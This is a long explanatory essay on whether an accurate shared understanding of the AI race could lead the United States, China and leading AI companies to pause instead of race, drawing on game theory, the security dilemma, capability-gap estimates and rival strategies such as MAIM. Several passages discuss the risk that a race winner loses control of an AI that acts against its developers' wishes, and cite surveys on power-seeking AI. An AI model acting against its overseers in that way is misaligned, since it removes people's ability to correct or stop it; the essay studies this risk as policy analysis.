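# Realism about the AI race, and whether understanding it would bring cooperation

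## The argument that understanding could bring cooperation

A few AI companies and the governments of the United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. Superintelligence would go further and far outperform people at nearly everything. Some of the competitors say they would rather go slower but cannot, because a rival would pull ahead. Several writers reply that the competitors race partly because they misjudge their own position. These writers argue that if both sides understood the strategic situation accurately, and each knew that the other did, cooperation would be the self-interested choice.

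The strategic situation here means who is developing advanced AI, what each developer can do and wants, what each stands to gain or lose from each outcome, and what each believes about the others. A company or state races when it sacrifices some safety to develop at full speed, and pauses when it holds back until safety work has caught up. Much of the worry about racing is about loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes, nobody can stop it, and every party suffers, including the winner of the race.

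### Who is racing, and for what

Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and international relations, treats the United States and China as the leading powers and expects the race between them to intensify along with their wider rivalry. American officials mostly describe the prize as security. Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI models are now the decisive tools of attack and defence in cyberspace, and that American security therefore depends on the largest possible lead over China; the NonZero Newsletter reprinted the passage. The Trump administration shares the aim. It dropped its predecessor's safety reporting requirements almost at once and six months later published an AI Action Plan with the title "Winning the Race",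 as Arbel and Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). (They think the contest with China is neither a real race nor worth running.)

The companies reason the same way. A 2026 LessWrong essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, summarizes their reasoning as "if we don't build it, then they will", where "they" may be OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or China, depending on who is speaking. This reasoning has to justify a pace that the public does not seem to want. The essay cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

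### Two games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two players, A and B, can each pause or race. A player's best move is the one that gives that player the best result, given what the other does. When both players are making their best move, neither can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this stable outcome a Nash equilibrium. Both players may still dislike it.

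In the tables below, 4 stands for a player's favourite outcome and 1 for the worst. A's number comes first. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is A's best move either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Learning more about the other side's plans does not help here, because A races whatever it learns, even if B promises to pause and A believes the promise.

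The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when the researchers Flood and Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play a version of it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists. It is still the first model analysts turn to. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a single round between the United States and China and finds that mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for racing relies on the prisoner's dilemma, and disputes that the model fits.

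The stag hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who stay at their posts will trap a stag together and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others go hungry. With the preferences that the political scientist Robert Jervis assigned to the hunters in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the table becomes:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
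| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best move is to do whatever B does. The two stable outcomes are that both pause or both race, and although both players prefer to pause, they can still end up racing. Jervis explains that a hunter in a stag hunt may give up on the stag, his first choice, because he suspects that another hunter does not understand the situation, cannot resist a rabbit, or distrusts a third. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, since it gives everyone else a reason to leave early.

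How much trust A needs before pausing depends on how bad it would be to pause alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the numbers measure value and not just rank, and that A puts the chance of B pausing at *p*. Pausing is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. If pausing alone would be a disaster, worth −6 instead of 1, A's order of preference stays the same, but A should pause only if *p* is above 8/9. Jervis makes the same point when he says that a hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day is likely to go for the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

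The two tables are identical except that the 3 and the 4 are swapped, so each side's first choice is to race alone in the prisoner's dilemma and to pause together in the stag hunt. If both sides came to see from an accurate account that winning alone was worse than a mutual pause, perhaps because the winner might well lose control of what it had built, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

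Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the race to superintelligence already has the second form, which they call a trust dilemma (also known as an assurance game or coordination game). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) allows for several cases. In one, both states prefer a mutual pause, but each fears pausing while the other races to a risky victory. In another, the states fear a rival moving first more than they fear catastrophe, and a race is the only stable outcome.

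Players can also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly with no known end. Jervis notes that their reasoning then comes to resemble that of players in a stag hunt. It is doubtful that repetition helps with AI if the race ends in a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, because the loser may get no later round in which to retaliate.

### The security dilemma

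States also face a difficulty that Rousseau's hunters do not, known as the security dilemma. Jervis observes that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Other states had to respond to what the fleet could do, whatever Britain intended. Two countries can end up in an arms race this way even if both would have been content to leave things as they were.

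Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worse when statesmen do not see that their own defensive arms may frighten others. Such statesmen reason that the other side knows they are peaceful, so it can object to their weapons only if it plans to attack. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who took Soviet fear as evidence of guilt. In 1949 Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. By the 1970s, Jervis thought, most American decision makers had come to accept that the Soviet Union might really fear an American attack, and he gives this as part of the explanation for détente.

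The severity of the dilemma also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a rival can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. If attack is easier and the forces look alike, even a state content with what it has must behave like an aggressor. If defence is easier and the forces look different, each state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and they can recognise an aggressor by the offensive weapons it buys.

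Jervis uses Europe before 1914 as an example of getting these facts wrong. Most leaders believed that the next war would be short and would reward whoever struck first. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. If leaders had known this, he writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. War might still have come, but without the pressure to strike first. This is about the closest historical precedent for the claim that understanding technology correctly could have changed what rivals wanted to do.

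### Drexler's version

Eric Drexler, a researcher at RAND Europe who earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has developed the claim furthest for AI. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk whose title refers to futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present, Drexler (2018) distinguished "realistic" technologies, which physics and engineering allow, from "credible" ones, which serious people are willing to discuss. He complained that the two sets do not overlap, so governments plan for a future that will not happen instead of one that might. He said that AI services at a superintelligent level were realistic, but that policy circles would talk only about extensive uses of high-end AI. He also considered it realistic to reach complete defensive stability, in which each side can protect itself without being able to threaten the others, while only some movement in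 that direction was credible.

He did not expect talk alone to close the gap. He predicted that at some point "reality will give a hard shove" and the assumptions behind existing policy will collapse. If people have done the intellectual work by then, many institutions will be able to turn to the same alternative, "with everyone knowing that everyone else knows" that it is better.

Drexler explains this misjudgment further in his later essays. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), each great power can seek either defensive stability or offensive superiority, which gives four combinations. But states choose only among options they believe feasible, and they dismiss mutual defence as technically implausible. Since neither will accept domination by the other, that leaves the arms race, which everyone then calls the realistic option. Drexler thinks this is a failure of knowledge and imagination.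 He notes that people who assume superintelligent AI could do almost anything also tacitly assume it could not make defence work.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reproduces in a footnote, has the same omission. Its author considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it gained a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, it gained an offensive one. If both built, the railways cancelled out and Britain had wasted a good deal of money. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis remarks that leaving out the case in which neither built strongly biased the analysis.

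Drexler thinks understanding can achieve some of what people usually expect from diplomacy. "Changes in perceived options can change perceived interests", he writes in the 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He also argues there that AI could produce so much wealth that a fair share would be worth nearly as much as the whole. In his view, understanding the race accurately includes recognizing how much is unknown. Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) maintains that no state can now be justifiably confident of winning, because none knows which methods will work next, what its rival has developed or stolen, or how a war between AI-equipped forces would go. He is more confident about the long run, when he expects AI to make it possible to design and build defensive systems very quickly and on a very large scale. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic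 outside guide, calls his approach "strategic judo", which means changing the situation so that the powerful push towards good outcomes for their own reasons.

Drexler does not say that understanding is enough. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says that the pressures lead towards cooperation "but not automatically", because abundance gives rivals a motive to cooperate but does not make them safer from each other. To be safe, they need working defences and some assurance that nobody is preparing to strike. A footnote in Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) adds that recognising shared interests does not guarantee that anyone will act on them.

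### The links

Put together, the argument needs six things to be true.

1. **An accurate account exists.** Someone can work out the dangers, the rivals' positions, the value of winning and the available alternatives well enough to guide a decision.
2. **It changes what each side wants to do.** A government or company that believes the account would rather pause than race, at least if its rival pauses too.
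3. **Each side learns that the other has changed.** In the strongest form this is common knowledge: each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
4. **Promises can be checked.** Each side has some means of verification, a way to find out whether the other is keeping an agreement.
5. **The account reaches those who decide.** Analysts may understand the situation long before presidents and chief executives do.
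6. **They act on it.** The people in charge follow the account even where habit, career or domestic politics pulls the other way.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Two governments might both come to prefer a pause but keep racing because neither can see what happens in the other's data centres. Analysts in both capitals might agree but never persuade a minister. If each link had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all six would hold about 53% of the time. At 80% per link, that figure would fall to about 26%.

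An accurate understanding can also make conflict more likely. In the 1950s the superpowers relied on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could have destroyed, and Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had grasped this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. People who understand the security dilemma may also see it where it is absent. In the 1930s, British leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security.

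## What a realistic account has to measure

A government or company choosing between racing and pausing needs to know how far ahead or behind it is, how fast that is changing, how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI, and what its rival wants. At the end of 2026, there are good public estimates for some of these, but hardly any for the ones that would matter most to the decision.

### The gap between the leading companies

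A company with a comfortable lead can take time for safety work, but one with a rival close behind fears that any delay will lose it first place. The usual measure of such leads is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Eight days later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

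Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Anthropic's five-point jump equaled about four months of progress at that rate, and the resulting lead lasted about a week.

Small differences in score can mean more or less than they seem to. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for November, give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower. They give Astra a 72% chance against Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score as Astra. The order also changes with the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in programming. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on a newer benchmark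 of 206 tasks in eleven fields, but call it bad at software engineering. If the race depends on AI that helps to build the next AI, programming may matter more than the average score. Models with high scores can also fall short at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

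### The gap between the United States and China

The gap between the United States and China is wider, and estimates of it disagree more. Epoch AI found, in data through the end of 2025, that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

That average is less certain than it looks, because every score has a margin of error. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from seven and a half months earlier. But the range for its score was 141.0 to 147.2. At the top of that range it would have matched xAI's Grok 4, then less than five months old, and at the bottom OpenAI's o3-mini, then ten months old.

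Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail the best American ones ranged from weeks to nine months during 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models (Chris McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Council on Foreign Relations). Analysts thought it could narrow the gap to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The American and British governments' AI institutes then tested its hacking ability and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed,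 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

Other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This is a fair proxy because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI put that gap at an average of four months in the first part of 2026. For hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has held since. A Moonshot model with weights published in November did about as well as one that Anthropic had finished by June.

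One well-known measure shows almost no gap between American and Chinese AI. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed". ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* explains that this was based on a 2.7% American lead on Arena in March. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. Since 3% is more than 2.7%, the two figures may not measure the same thing.

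Arena asks users to vote for the better of two answers and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. A percentage gap between ratings means little, since the scale has no natural zero. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. That may be a fair measure of the gap on everyday questions, which both models answer well, but it is weak evidence about research or hacking. For hard tasks, four to nine months is a reasonable range for the lag at the end of 2026.

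Even a precise figure for how far China lags would not tell Washington how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) take up that question in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on another's answers). If most of China's progress is derived, China would slow down too, and a pause would shrink the American lead less than the raw gap implies. If most of it is home-grown, China would catch up in a few months. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and American companies could do something about it.

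A realistic account also has to track more than one Chinese company. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) writes that the United States has three frontier firms, while China has a changing group of dozens.

### The pace

How much a seven-month lead matters depends on how much AI improves in that time. The evaluation group METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives a time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

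A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. A rival seven months behind on the same curve would have a horizon of seven hours, about a quarter of the leader's 27. If the trend held for another year, the leader's horizon would be 270 hours and the rival's 70. So a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in what its models can do widens.

METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so the horizon for messier work may be shorter. The trend may also be steepening as AI takes over more of AI research. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported in early November that evaluators believed Anthropic's pace had doubled.

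Forecasts differ by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. These forecasts are for different milestones, but people would still plan differently for each.

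### What the companies have not released

All the scores above are for models that outsiders can use. The companies' own staff use newer models, and those are the ones that matter if a lead in AI research helps a company extend that lead.

The delay between a model's first use outside its company and its public release is a minimum for how long the company had the model before the public did. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 and released a model of the same class to everyone on 9 June, about two months later. Both models existed inside their companies for some time before outsiders used them.

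Linford reported that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. Axios wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. But these reports don't show where an unreleased model would fall on Epoch AI's scale. We can say only that the hidden lead was two months or more in at least one case, and that it may now be much larger.

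This adds an error of unknown size to the comparison with China. The real gap is wider than the public one if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, and narrower if Chinese companies hold back more.

### The probability of losing control

The number that could most change a government's mind is *q*, the probability that the winner of the race loses control of what it has built. It is also the number with the weakest evidence.

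*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that 40% of researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, also asked for the probability of human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% when they asked about advances in AI generally, and 10% when they asked other respondents about this happening because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. If the wording of a question can double the median answer, the researchers did not have a settled number in mind.

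People inside the companies also give high figures. The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and think it still calls for caution, because ignoring the warnings could do so much harm.

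Even a consensus on these questions would not determine *q*, because the surveys cover AI in general, over long periods, regardless of who builds it or how carefully. A pause is worthwhile only if it lowers *q*, so a government deciding whether to pause needs two values that the surveys did not collect, one for a system built in a race and one for a system built after a pause.

### What outsiders can see

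Chips are the easiest thing to count, because they are physical goods that mostly cross borders. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. Trade data also reveal some smuggling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for October, describes figures suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Epoch AI's researchers have also studied one of China's largest data centres from outside. Such counts go out of date quickly, though, because the computing power added each quarter is doubling every nine months.

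Staff are harder to track, but companies have to advertise for them. *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) discusses what Chinese companies' job postings reveal about their work.

Outsiders mostly cannot see the ideas behind AI progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing by 4.5 times a year, with better algorithms adding a factor of three and improvements made after the main training adding another three. Multiplied together, these come to about 40 times a year. Computing power accounts for only about 40% of that growth, measured by its share of the doublings, so an observer who knew the location of every chip would still miss more than half of what drives progress. Rendall and colleagues contrast this with earlier arms races,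 where each side could count planes and missiles. They worry that two states could reach different conclusions about the balance of power and go to war, each expecting to win.

Spies can learn things that satellites and customs records do not show, and some writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any lead short-lived. But a government that published its spies' findings would help its rival find the spies, so the best evidence about a rival is often the hardest to include in an account that both sides could read.

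### The money at stake

Somebody would have to bear the cost of a pause. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. At the end of the first day investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. A securities filing earlier that month, which *Fortune* reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, showed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

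Commitments on that scale make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, and revenue depends on better models. So a company that might otherwise prefer a mutual pause has a reason to fear one. The more of the $895 billion it could cancel or postpone, the less it has to fear, so a realistic account would need the same information for every leading company. The share price is a poorer guide to the stakes, since it fell below $83 within a week of the offering and was about 45% above that price by 4 December.

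According to ciw.news, private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to one. Chinese state funds also invest in AI, so the true ratio is lower, but it is not clear by how much.

### What China wants

Even when two countries have the same chips and models, the game between them depends on whether each would rather win alone or pause together. The United States has made its ambitions public. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote both, but add that Washington has been inconsistent, because it has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

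Many Americans assume that China's leaders want the same thing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes this in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of a China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They do not see China, at least in public, talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from the American technology industry, which they compare to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from rivalry, and exaggerated foreign threats.

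There is also positive evidence that Beijing cares most about wide adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to ciw.news. Its leading companies publish model weights that American rivals can download, which does not fit well with seeking a decisive advantage. China has a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and a government that wanted to win a race would probably concentrate it, but Gul describes dozens of competing firms.

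All of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A secret programme would leave the same public record. The American industry stands to gain from a race, which is a reason to check its claims about China but does not make them false. China may also be holding back only because it lacks chips, in which case its aims could change as soon as the supply improved. Rendall and colleagues themselves point to a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne, although the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The same data centres can serve factories or a superintelligence project, so counting them cannot show which one China is pursuing.

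On balance, the evidence suggests that China's present policy is adoption. It is a much weaker guide to what China would do if its leaders became convinced that the United States was about to win. Rendall and colleagues expect that they might then feel compelled to race, so a false claim that China is racing could lead it to do so.

### What would make the account credible

Even if analysts in one country got all of this right, their rivals would have reason to doubt them, because each side gains if the other slows down. For example, an American strategist would want Beijing to read an American report concluding that China cannot win.

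An estimate of China's lag is more useful as a range. A sceptical reader can find a benchmark to refute any single figure, whether it puts China weeks behind, nine months behind, or level. A statement that the gap is four to nine months on hard tasks and close to zero in users' votes is duller but much harder to dismiss. A government can also use the range to see which of its decisions would be the same at both ends.

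Claims that a rival can check are more useful than claims it has to take on trust. China can check only part of the July test of Kimi K3. Moonshot published K3's weights a few days later, so Chinese researchers could run similar tests on their own copy. But the American models in the comparison were unnamed, so China can't check their average of 76.2%, which is the result favorable to the United States.

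A realistic account should keep lower bounds on what AI can do separate from forecasts. A public model can complete a 27-hour task half the time, and an unreleased model has produced a proof. Both are findings about the present, and they stay true even if progress stalls. A prediction that AI will replace the best researchers in 2027 may well come true, but if an account rests on it and it fails, readers will dismiss the findings along with the forecast.

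The most demanding test of an account is whether its author could give the same text to the American and Chinese governments. An author fails it by telling Washington that China is weeks behind, to win support for more spending, while telling Beijing that it can never catch up, to win support for a pause. Both governments will eventually read both versions. A text that passes has to leave out whatever either side learned from spies, which includes some of the best evidence on hidden models and intentions.

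An account can pass all these tests and still contradict itself. In the subtitle of his 2024 essay *Incoherent AI Scenarios Are a Threat*, Drexler warns that incoherence "could be lethal". He objects to scenarios that include very powerful AI in one place and leave it out in another. In a common example, AI speeds up the leading company's research many times over while its rivals continue at human speed. But if the best downloadable models are only four to seven months behind, the rivals will soon have AI researchers too, and an estimate of the leader's advantage has to include them.

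A realistic account also has to measure time, which is easy to forget. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and they illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. A forecaster who expects that pace cannot also assume that diplomats will have years to negotiate a pause once the danger is clear. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could also help monitor arms control agreements, so it is inconsistent to assume that both sides will have superhuman weapons designers but only human inspectors.

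## Rival accounts that each claim to be realistic

People who agree about the benchmark scores, the chips and the spending still recommend opposite policies, and most of them call their own policy the realistic one. A realist is ordinarily someone who sees the facts as they are, but in international relations the word means someone who believes that states put their own survival first because no higher authority will protect them. A person can hold that theory and still be wrong about the facts.

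### AGI realism

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, calls his position "AGI realism" and contrasts it with both people who expect AI to bring doom and people who want to build it as fast as possible. In *Parting Thoughts*, the closing chapter of his essay series, he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world understand what is coming.

He mainly argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, that China can still build it first, and that free countries might not survive if it did. He concludes that the United States must lead. He also argues for a lead on safety grounds. He thinks controlling superhuman AI is a solvable problem, but one that developers could easily fail at during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. A country would need a healthy lead to be able to slow down at that point.

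Aschenbrenner expected the American government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no startup can handle superintelligence. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner also wants labs as secure as a bomber programme and nuclear deterrence against strikes on American data centres. He expects governments to race harder once they understand the stakes.

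The argument that a national lead allows time for caution is incomplete, because American companies also compete with each other. Chinese models trail by months, but Anthropic's latest lead over OpenAI lasted about a week. An American company that slowed down would lose to another American company long before it lost to a Chinese one. The national lead improves safety only if someone can make all the American companies slow down together, and this may be the best argument for his government project.

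*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner's realism helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who found that governments in the twentieth century failed to remove threats to all of humanity because they kept treating them as problems of national defence. This is a good reason to be careful about repeating Aschenbrenner's conclusion, but it does not show that his premises are false. They could have been true before his account had any influence.

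### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also think that superintelligence could upset the balance of power, but they conclude that a bid for dominance would fail because rivals would wreck the project before it finished. Rivals could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. All of this would take far fewer resources than winning the race themselves, and would be less bad for them than living under the winner. If every state knows this about the others, none can expect its own bid to succeed.

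"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if a state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper considers MAIM the default, so it holds that deterrence already works and governments only need to keep it stable. It opposes an American crash programme because that would invite sabotage.

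The usual objection is that nobody knows what would trigger the sabotage. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for superintelligence might look like a new data centre, a rumour about an unreleased model, or a group of researchers who have stopped publishing. A low threshold will catch ordinary commercial AI, and a state that attacks its rival's ordinary industry is starting a war. With a high threshold, the attack may come too late, when the AI is already helping to defend the project. States would also have little time to argue over whether a project had crossed the line, because at the current pace time horizons would triple during six months of talks.

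In Root's RAND model of June 2026, a single-round game, the stable outcome is that both sides sabotage each other. This is weaker support for MAIM than it first appears, because MAIM succeeds when the threat of sabotage is enough and nobody has to carry it out. The outcome is stable only in the game theorist's sense that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone, which is compatible with constant attacks.

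Root then extends the game to include "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition and instability worse, even repeated play, which usually helps players cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both sides, such as misuse, proliferation and misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend).

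### Premises that defeat the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against Aschenbrenner from his own premises. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states are rational and aware of this, since otherwise China would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman grant both premises for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

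The first danger is war. If the winner can cancel the loser's nuclear deterrent, the loser has a reason to attack before the winner finishes. China might not attack if it did not grasp what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep its project secret, but Soviet spies got into the original Manhattan Project, and this one would be much bigger. China might also hold off if it thought it could win, but the race would have to be so close that nobody had time for safety. If China can steal the research, the United States loses its lead, but preventing theft gives China more reason to attack.

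Seeking a decisive advantage also risks loss of control, because an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage almost requires very fast progress, which gives developers the least time to learn how to control what they are building.

The last danger is that the few people who controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so a race meant to protect democracy could end it. Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement not to build superintelligence, with enough checking for each side to trust the other.

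They model the choice as a stag hunt. In their illustrative numbers, pausing together is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and pausing alone 0. A state should then pause if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will pause too, so they think the checks could be far from perfect. But that result depends heavily on pausing alone being worth 0, and they also assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst thing that can happen to it. If pausing alone is worth −100, the state has to be 93% sure its rival will pause. They could answer that a race is nearly as bad as defeat, and if racing together is worth −90, the threshold drops to 56%. So they have to show that a race is about as dangerous as losing, not just that it is dangerous.

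In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at the same game in a different way. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and revise it in three steps. The numbers show only the order of each state's preferences.

| | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
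| Racing is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The danger of racing takes up most of their argument, but the first revision, which adds that danger, leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about dominance then make racing alone and pausing together equally valuable, and the benefits of cooperation make pausing together better. Their case would have been stronger if they had lowered the value of racing alone as well as racing together, since a state that races alone can also lose control of its AI.

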